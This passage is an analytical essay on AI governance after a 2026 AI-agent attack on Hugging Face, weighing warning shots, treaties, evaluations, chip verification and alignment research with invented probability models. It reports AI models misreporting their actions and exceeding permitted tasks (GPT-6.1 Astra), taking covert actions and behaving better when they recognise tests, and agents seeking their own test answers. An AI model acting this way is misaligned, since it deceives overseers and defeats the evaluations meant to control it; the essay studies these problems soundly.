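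The evidence is weaker for the best-known call for restraint. On 28 July, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". InfoCity reports that the attack prompted the letter, but the statement they signed doesn't mention it. The reason the signatories give is that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

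The timing also suggests that work on the letter began before OpenAI's disclosure. The letter came out only a week afterwards, and the organisers had to agree on a text and find more than a thousand signatories at rival companies. According to The Decoder, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise it. Still, the attack could have persuaded hesitant employees to sign. Fortune reports widespread alarm inside the companies, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* connects the dangers in the letter with those the attack demonstrated. A reasonable guess is that the attack affected how many people signed and how much attention they got more than whether there was a letter.

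An obvious alternative explanation is that rising capability made both the attack and the letter more likely. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in her comment on the letter that AI agents could now find and exploit weaknesses in real software, citing tests as evidence. Those results would have worried her even if every test environment had contained the agents.

The letter also asks for much less than a treaty. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which strongly supports it, stresses that the signatories want to prepare ways to coordinate in future and aren't asking anyone to slow down now. One signatory quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response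 in a crisis. If the letter succeeds, it would mainly affect the last of the four steps, because governments would have a policy ready when a worse incident came.

Campaigners had wanted more than this for years. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* compares the letter with the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development. Demonstrators held a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026, five days before Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion, so the attack can't have prompted the march. A photograph of it accompanies Huo (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes marches on AI companies' offices at which protesters demanded that chief executives promise to pause if all their competitors did. Its author believed that some of those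 executives already sympathised with the idea.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

One of the executives was probably Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In an older interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, he said that industries can bend to the needs of the state in an emergency, but that AI had produced only "a line on a graph" and no clear and present danger. Huo reports that by 12 September 2026, he and Altman were both calling for AI development to slow. The contrast fits the theory that people in his position were waiting for a warning shot. But the line on the graph had also risen a great deal since the interview, and several more incidents had come to light since July. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* dismisses Amodei's proposal as unrealistic and suggests that it is mostly about political control of AI, so not everyone saw it as simply a reaction to danger.

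OpenAI did slow down for a while. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, and the next day it announced a pause in training its most advanced models, according to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. These dates link the pause much more closely to the September disclosure than to the July attack. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but this was because its researchers had examined the model and were worried about its unauthorised behaviour.

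These decisions show that incidents and worrying test results can produce restraint within days when a single company has the authority to act. They are much weaker evidence about treaties, because OpenAI could resume whenever it liked and didn't need a rival to agree. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* estimates that taking any one company out of the race would slow progress by less than 10%, and suggests that it could speed progress up if the company's staff and computing power went to the leader. On that view, a pause by one company is useful mainly as a step towards an agreement among all of them.

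### Governments

In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The timing is weak evidence that the attack caused the bill, since legislators usually need more than a few days to write one, but the attack may have affected when they introduced it. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and that she asked how many more warnings from scientists and engineers legislators would need. She cited expert opinion, which campaigners can produce without an accident.

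President Trump's position changed much less. He said AI needed watching and had "some bad elements", but also that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle it. The kind of treaty considered here would be such a regulation.

The United States and China did, however, agree to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi Jinping then made the agreement when they met in Washington. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also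 expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These reports describe a conversation between two leaders, and it remains unclear whether officials held the formal exchange due by November.

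The alert channel is the part that looks most like a response to the summer's incidents, and it closely resembles what states agreed on after Chernobyl. But the two leaders had already met in Beijing in May, and their governments had reasons to talk about AI that were unrelated to Hugging Face, including trade and the fear of a military misunderstanding. The agreement about military decisions addresses a danger that the July attack didn't involve. The talks also didn't end the race. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

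### The chance of a treaty after a warning shot

If the attack on Hugging Face counts as a warning shot, the probability of a warning shot is now 1, and the probability of a treaty given a warning shot, P(T|W), is the same as the probability of a treaty, P(T). A forecaster who put a warning shot at the top of a list in early 2026 was then right about the event, but it had led to no treaty by late November. Forecasts about future warning shots are now useful only if they specify a particular kind.

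The lack of a treaty after four months is only weak evidence that none will come. Suppose that in July a forecaster gave a 30% chance that the attack would eventually lead to a treaty, and a 20% chance that any such treaty would arrive within four months. Since none arrived, the forecast should fall to 0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70), or about 26%. The speed of the other responses matters more. In those four months, people noticed the attack and accepted that an AI agent had carried it out, but they disagreed about who was to blame and then made opposing demands. The process stalled at the steps where an attack that killed no one and seemed to have a simple technical fix was most likely to fail as a warning shot.

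A fatal incident involving a system whose developers had followed all the recommended precautions would be much harder to blame on carelessness, so P(T|W) is probably higher for an incident like that, though there is no example from 2026. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who studies China's military use of AI, expects fatal mistakes to happen repeatedly until a catastrophic one forces everyone to think again, according to VOA. If he is right, even some fatal accidents would not be enough. P(T|W) could be lower for a pandemic that killed millions than for the July attack, because AI's part in the pandemic might stay hidden.

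The year's events are also better evidence that a treaty is likely given a warning shot, a high P(T|W), than that a warning shot *makes* a treaty more likely. If growing capability causes both incidents and political pressure, treaties will be more common in futures with warning shots even if the incidents change few minds. The clearest effect of the July attack is the alliance for defensive AI, which does nothing to bring a treaty closer.

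## How evaluations, treaties and alignment research depend on one another

In the invented model, a warning shot leads to a treaty half the time if good evaluations exist and a tenth of the time if they don't. An accident can frighten governments into negotiating, but they still have to agree on what to forbid, and each has to know that the others are complying. Evaluations can help them decide what to forbid, but checking compliance takes separate tools.

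### A treaty that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let AI development continue until tests show that a model is too dangerous. States would first set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Above that threshold, a developer would have to let public testers examine the model at intervals during its development. Governments would have to make sure that the developer paused if the testers found an unacceptable risk that people would lose control of the model, that it would malfunction in some other way, or that someone would misuse it.

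The computing limit is needed because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it or even released it, so regulators use computation as a rough guide. The guide is very rough, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the limit anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Any limit also has to come down as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. If it comes down too slowly, some dangerous models will stay below it and never reach the testers.

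The testers would mostly work for AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to examine advanced models. They would need access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers. Governments may refuse to give foreigners that much access, so each institute would probably test the models built in its own country, and the United States and China would have to accept each other's results.

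Neither China nor the United States is ready for this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority over the most advanced models. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, many of the Chinese experts with the most technical knowledge work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models. The main American testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

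### What goes wrong if the tests are poor

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's score, and no one can foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK's institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be useless to an amateur in a laboratory. He suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs with AI can do the laboratory work.

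Suppose, with invented numbers again, that developers train 100 models above the limit and 10 of them are dangerous. The tests catch 8 of the 10 and raise a false alarm about 9 of the 90 safe ones. Governments then impose 17 pauses, more than half of them on safe models, while two dangerous models go ahead. The false alarms matter for the treaty's survival because each one gives a government a reason to think it is accepting limits for no benefit.

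The effect of weak tests also depends on who has the burden of proof when results are inconclusive. If testers have to prove danger before a pause, weak tests let nearly every model through. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that developers prove safety instead. With weak tests, that would stop nearly every model, because developers can't yet explain how their models reach conclusions. The conditional treaty leaves unclear whether inconclusive results would require a pause. Its proponents want the institutes to "be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause begins when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable.

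Good evaluations are therefore necessary for this kind of treaty, but for treaties in general they are only helpful. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research from the start. It needs no alarming test result to begin. It would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, though, and somebody would need a way to tell when that was. (Reassuring test results can also make governments less interested in a treaty.)

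### Checking that the other side complies

Evaluations measure a model, whereas verification checks whether a state is keeping its promises. Even perfect evaluations would not help if a government hid a model from the testers.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance if both were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They focus on the specialised chips that train AI, because these are physical objects made in fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors would locate the chips, then check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. If the agreement relies on evaluations, inspectors would also have to confirm that the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses.

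| Mechanism | What it would do | How ready it was, in Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Record who has how many chips, and where | Under a year away |
| Inspections and cameras | Confirm that declared chips stay where they should be | Possible at once, if states let inspectors in |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Stop separate groups from training one large model together | Needs only minor changes to existing technology |
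| Chips that report their own location | Show roughly where each chip is, from how quickly it answers distant servers | At least two years away |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside each chip | Report the chip's location or check its work | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |
| Running declared work again | Show whether a developer described a training run truthfully | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
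| Sealed computing environment for tests | Let testers examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against a state |

Most of the verification methods studied needed years of research, but on-site inspectors can often substitute for missing technology, so political will and technical progress can partly make up for each other. Governments frightened enough to admit foreign inspectors could start with registers and cameras, while more suspicious ones would have to wait for chips that can report on themselves without revealing anything else.

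Two years after those estimates, the harder methods still don't seem to be ready. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the security built into chips was arguably not robust enough. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western academics, wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026) that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

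Hidden chips are probably the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could control the chips that states declare, if necessary by cutting the power, and could track new ones from the factory. Finding chips that already exist is harder. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They may miss smaller ones, which also have fewer employees who might talk.

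A treaty that can be enforced when a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips might become unenforceable if one takes only 5,000. But if inspectors tracked every new chip, any hidden stock of chips couldn't grow and would slowly wear out.

Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. *Verification for International AI Governance* is fairly optimistic. It finds that, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, if the political will exists. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model will fall, and whether governments will let inspectors in before that happens.

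States can sign an agreement without verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue the United States and China set up in September 2026 has no way to verify or enforce anything. But verification is close to necessary for a binding limit between rivals, because without it each would have to trust the other to comply on something it thinks could decide who is more powerful. The American think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

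### When extra time helps alignment research

A treaty helps alignment research mainly by delaying more dangerous systems while researchers work. The invented model assumes this delay doubles the chance of alignment success, from 0.3 to 0.6. Whether that is realistic depends on how much extra time helps the research.

Suppose researchers have a 7% chance of solving the problem in each year that it remains unsolved. If a race between companies gives them five years, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.93^5, or 30%. To reach 60% they would need nearly 13 years, so the treaty would have to hold for a long time to have the effect the model assumes.

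The next table also shows results for slower research, with a 3% chance of success each year. The last column uses the 7% rate but adds a 3% chance, in each year of the treaty, that a secret project causes a catastrophe. Once development resumes, the chance of a safe outcome is 90% if researchers have succeeded and 10% if they haven't.

| Length of treaty | Alignment success at 7% a year | Alignment success at 3% a year | Safe outcome, at 7% a year with secret projects |
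|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 14% | 0.29 |
| 10 years | 52% | 26% | 0.38 |
| 15 years | 66% | 37% | 0.40 |
| 20 years | 77% | 46% | 0.39 |
| 30 years | 89% | 60% | 0.32 |

Even if the annual chance of success stays at 7%, extra time has diminishing returns. The second five years add 21 percentage points to the total chance of success and the next five add 15, because it becomes more likely that researchers have already succeeded. Real returns might fall faster, since people tend to try their most promising ideas first.

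A treaty could slow alignment research if the research needs more capable models than the treaty allows. If research advanced 3% a year under a treaty and 7% a year in a race, ten years of the treaty would leave researchers worse off than five years of racing. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would therefore let an international laboratory build larger models. One of them, by Tolga Bilge, would also have that laboratory work on alignment. Scholefield and colleagues themselves allow no exemption for such a laboratory. An exemption would let the research continue, but it would also let someone build the systems that everyone else fears.

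Researchers can still do a lot with current models, but the results may not apply to future ones. Scher and Thiergart consider whether developers could make AI systems follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break a treaty. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for future ones. If so, researchers could use up the whole delay on current models without learning how to control the next ones.

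Other dangers also continue during the delay. In the last column, the chance of a safe outcome peaks at 0.40 around 15 years, then declines because each further year adds more risk from secret projects than research removes. The chance is 0.34 for a five-year race with no treaty. A five-year treaty does worse than the race because it adds the risk of secret projects without adding time.

These figures assume that the treaty ends on a fixed date. If reliable tests could show when researchers had succeeded, governments could keep the treaty until then and end it straight away. Call the chance of a safe outcome in that case V. Each year there is a 97% chance that no secret project causes a catastrophe. If none does, researchers either succeed, with probability 0.07, or find themselves back where they started:

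V = 0.97 × (0.07 × 0.9 + 0.93 × V), so V ≈ 0.62

Reliable tests therefore add 0.22 to the best fixed-length treaty. They add nothing to the race, in which developers are assumed to go ahead after five years whatever the tests show. (The calculation also assumes that the treaty can last as long as it has to, which is generous.)

The extra time a treaty provides helps alignment research if the research can continue under the treaty's limits and the treaty holds well enough. That time is necessary only if the AI race would otherwise end before researchers solve alignment. People disagree about whether it would because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

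### Tests of alignment, and models that recognise them

Alignment researchers need evaluations because a training method that looks sensible may not work. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, show both the usefulness and the weakness of such tests. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information. Across more than 180 test situations unlike those in its training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

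After the training, the model took fewer covert actions in tests, but its written reasoning sometimes mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers made the model more aware of this, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. The researchers needed the tests to learn that the training had any effect, but nobody yet knows how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

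Other models of that period could recognise tests too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to their own test, so they evidently had some idea that they were taking one.

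The numbers in the earlier example get worse if models can recognise tests. If half of the dangerous models that the tests caught before now behave well whenever they detect signs of a test, the tests catch 4 of the 10 dangerous models instead of 8. The other 6 pass along with 81 safe models, so 6.9% of the models that pass are dangerous, up from 2.4%. The testers see fewer alarming results and might well conclude that models are getting safer.

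When a model can recognize tests, a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one, because a model trying to look safe would have no reason to fail on purpose. Tests of ability are an exception, since a model might fail them to seem harmless. Models that recognize tests are therefore a bigger problem for a treaty that lets models proceed after good results than for one that only uses bad results as a warning.

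Alignment progress would make tests more reliable, since a model that honestly reports what it did is much easier to examine. But testers can't assume honesty when they are testing for it, so they need other evidence, such as records of the model's actions or measurements of its inner workings. In practice, alignment research also needs evaluations, because without them a technique might work, but nobody would have good grounds for relying on it.

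### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because of its own test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the first news report didn't identify.

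The tests also showed that OpenAI had to choose between a model that persists and one that reliably stops at the limits of its permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A test of ability alone would have counted this persistence as an improvement.

The case is good evidence that an evaluation can change an important decision. Like OpenAI's pause in training, it is weak evidence about treaties because no rival had to agree. OpenAI also ran the tests itself and decided how bad a result had to be to hold the model back. It had a commercial reason to do so, since few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model that obeyed its users perfectly while helping them build weapons would be a harder test of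 a company's restraint.

The delay was also short. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. If the new model does better on the two evaluations that its predecessor failed, that could be because OpenAI made it more trustworthy or because it is better at recognising tests. Outsiders who don't know which evaluations those were can't start to work out which explanation is right. As the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) points out, developers' own reports don't replace outside oversight.

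### Effects that come back round

Several of these links form loops. Better evaluations could make a conditional treaty workable, and the treaty could give researchers time to improve evaluations further. Alignment progress could also make a treaty easier to verify, and the treaty could give researchers time for more alignment progress. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could test each country's models without revealing their secrets, which would be extremely useful, but trusting it would take considerable alignment progress.

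The longer a treaty lasts, the more time researchers have to find ways of training powerful models with less computation. Dangerous projects then become easier to hide, and governments may lose confidence that everyone is complying. This is one reason Scher and colleagues propose restricting dangerous research as well as large training runs, although a broad restriction could also stop some of the alignment work that the treaty was supposed to make time for.

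Evaluations and treaties can each depend on the other without contradiction, because they can do so at different times. Evaluations in 2027 might help bring about a treaty in 2029, which leads to better evaluations in 2032. A list that gives evaluations a single place either covers only one of those dates or mixes them together. Two people could therefore describe the same future but order the list differently. One might put evaluations before the treaty because they make it possible, while the other puts them after it because good evaluations will take longer than the present race allows.

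## When one development replaces or weakens another

A treaty can make alignment success more likely, but it may also be less needed if alignment succeeds. Two developments are *substitutes* when each adds less to safety once the other is present. One development *undermines* another when it makes the other less likely.

An analogy from Cappelen and colleagues shows the difference between replacing a development and weakening it. Two companies can each send a boat to someone stranded on a desert island. The boats are substitutes, because either one can bring the castaway home and a second adds nothing. But if the second company hears about the first boat and keeps its own in port, the first boat has undermined the second, and the castaway will not be rescued if the first boat sinks.

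### Treaties and alignment success as substitutes

In the invented model, the chance of a safe outcome depends on two of the four developments directly:

| | No treaty | Treaty | What the treaty adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment success | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Alignment success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| What alignment success adds | 0.8 | 0.4 | |

The two are therefore substitutes, but the treaty also doubles the chance of alignment success, from 0.3 to 0.6. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason slowing down might help so much. If a race makes new AI systems replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

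The treaty's two effects overlap. If it protected people directly but did nothing for alignment research, the chance of a safe outcome would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is 0.28 more than without a treaty. If it gave researchers time but no direct protection, the chance would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, a gain of 0.24. These gains add up to 0.52, but the treaty's actual gain is 0.40. The 0.12 difference comes from substitution. In 30% of futures, the treaty brings about an alignment success that would not have happened otherwise, so its direct protection, which would have raised the chance of a safe outcome by 0.4, is no longer needed.

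The treaty also helps less if alignment turns out to be easy. If researchers had a 0.8 chance of success without a treaty and 0.9 with one, the treaty would raise the chance of a safe outcome only from 0.74 to 0.86. Its gain would fall from 0.40 to 0.12 even though the treaty hadn't changed.

### Misuse and careless rivals

The zero in the table is probably its least realistic number. An aligned AI system does what its developers intend, and some of them may intend harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who intended it: no one, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. Successful alignment would do most to prevent the cases where the AI intends it. It might even help a state that wanted to kill people, because the state's AI systems would obey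 it.

A good alignment method also does nothing for systems built by careless rivals who don't use it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

If these dangers are serious, a treaty would still help after alignment success. The next table changes only how safe humanity is with alignment success and no treaty.

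| Danger from misuse and careless rivals | Safety with alignment success alone | Safety with both | What a treaty adds without alignment success | What a treaty adds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the moderate case, the treaty is useful whether or not alignment succeeds, but the two developments are still substitutes. They become complements only when alignment success alone gives less than a 0.5 chance of safety, because a treaty then adds more than 0.4. So someone can accept the objection that aligned AI needs a treaty and still consistently think that alignment progress makes a treaty less valuable. To do much about misuse, the treaty would also have to restrict who can build powerful systems and stay in force after researchers had solved alignment.

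### The accident that safety work prevents

Substitution reduces what a development adds, but undermining another development can cancel the benefit altogether. Suppose alignment progress raises the chance of alignment success by 0.05, whether or not there is a treaty. In the original model, this raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.40 to about 0.44. If the same progress makes governments complacent, so that the chance of a treaty drops from 0.15 to 0.05, the chance of a safe outcome falls back to 0.40.

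Cappelen and colleagues describe a much worse case, which they call the Crucial Scenario:

1. In 2030, developers build an AI system that can destroy a small city.
2. A safety technology stops the system, which would otherwise have destroyed the city.
3. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from becoming more capable.
4. By 2040, AI companies have built a system that can destroy humanity and get past the safety technology of 2030.
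5. Someone releases it, and it destroys humanity.

For the safety technology to have done harm overall, the loss of the city would also have had to produce a ban that lasted beyond 2040. Since accidents can lead to bans, Cappelen and colleagues argue that research aimed at *accident prevention* has a hidden opportunity cost.

They say the downside of preventing accidents is hard to estimate, since it depends on how likely accidents are to produce bans and how much bans matter for survival. Preventing any one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and it avoids the harm the accident would have done. A later ban also gives people more time to enjoy the benefits of AI. They therefore don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen.

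The invented model gives some idea of the sizes involved. A warning shot raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.36 to 0.46, so preventing the only one on its way would cost 0.10. But if another accident were 80% likely to come along anyway, preventing this one would cost just 0.02. A technology that also raised the chance of alignment success by three percentage points would make up for that. (The model leaves out the deaths in the city.)

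The third step is also doubtful. If an AI system tries to destroy a city and fails, even that near-accident might lead to a ban. The step is believable if the developer hides what happened, or if people take the system's failure as proof that the safeguards work. Test results can also serve as a warning, as they did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The scenario also relies on hindsight. In 2030, people would know that a city was about to be destroyed, but not that the technology would fail ten years later or that a ban would have lasted.

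Cappelen and colleagues recommend *accident leveraging*, which means making any accident or near-accident more likely to lead to a ban. For example, campaigners could hold the whole industry responsible for an accident instead of a few bad actors. This seems compatible with trying to prevent accidents. They also suggest, less convincingly, that supporters of this approach may have reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over requiring licenses before models are released, because licensing prevents more accidents. But a failed licensing test also provides a warning, without anyone dying, if regulators publish the result.

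### Delaying the first failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, offer a more general argument that doesn't depend on a ban. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her only makes the fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

- AI safety will fail at some point. (They suggest counting a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
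- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Safety measures that make disasters rarer also make the next one worse, because the danger grows during the longer wait. An optimist has to claim that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt this because safety measures rely on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety takes precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if AI helps with safety, the danger may sometimes outpace it.

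The argument holds only if failure remains likely, though it need not be certain. Suppose that without safety measures an early failure is certain and has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. With them, any failure comes later and has a 20% chance of doing so. The measures then do harm only if the later failure is more than 50% likely. That likelihood depends on how hard alignment is, which people were already arguing about. Another reply, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call mitigation, is that people can reduce the damage a failure does.

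A third group of replies, called holism, concerns effects beyond the first failure. One of these replies is that people learn more from a worse failure, as the climber might learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. If safety measures turn a small accident into a large one that humanity survives, they could make a ban more likely. In the Crucial Scenario, the measures instead turn it into one that nobody survives to learn from.

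### Reassuring test results

Evaluations can undermine a treaty by making people less worried. Being less worried is reasonable when the models are safer, but a good score may not show that they are. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that some safety benchmarks are highly correlated with general capability. Scores on these benchmarks can rise as models become more capable, even if the overall risk doesn't fall. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), organisations may also mislead others into believing that the risk is falling by presenting better reasoning as better adherence to human values.

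Accurate tests shouldn't reassure people on average. In the earlier example of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, each model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. After testing, the 83 that pass have a 2.4% chance and the 17 that fail have a 47% chance, so the average across all 100 is still 10%.

That balance breaks down if models can recognise tests. In the earlier example, 6.9% of the models that passed were dangerous when models could do this, so officials who still relied on the 2.4% figure would underestimate the danger nearly threefold. The balance also breaks down if companies publish only their good results. In both cases, evaluations could make a treaty less likely without making anyone safer.

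### Cheaper safety in a race

If alignment progress lets companies reach the same level of safety with fewer resources, they can use the freed resources to make their systems safer or to develop them faster. Which they choose depends on the competition they face.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it minds as much as it would a disaster.

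Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than seeing a rival win. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*)

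If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance.

Now suppose safety slows the teams only half as much, so that the team with the highest *c* − *s*/2 wins. Doubling every team's score doesn't change the winner and gives 2*c* − *s*, which is the original race with µ twice as large. Five teams would then choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. Reducing how much safety slows the teams doesn't backfire in this model, because a team then gains less of an advantage by skimping on safety.

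Later work is less reassuring. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always make AI systems safer. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* how a breakthrough could leave systems just as risky as before. A company that can build the same system more safely can also build a better-performing system at the old level of risk, and competition gives it a reason to do so. This is *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer.

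Suppose each unit of performance brings a 10% risk of disaster, and a company builds a system with one unit. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit to 5%. If competition pushes performance up to 1.5 units, the risk rises to 7.5%, and half the benefit is gone. At two units, the risk is back to 10%. But if no company can afford more than 1.2 units, the risk can't rise above 6%.

The result therefore depends on how much room companies have to increase performance. If they care little about safety, they are probably already pushing performance as far as they can afford, so a safety breakthrough lowers the risk. If they have been holding back because of the danger, a small breakthrough may encourage them to hold back less, so safety research may be most useful when companies are careless. When companies are cautious, only a large breakthrough is sure to help, because they reach the limit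 of what they can afford before they use up the whole benefit.

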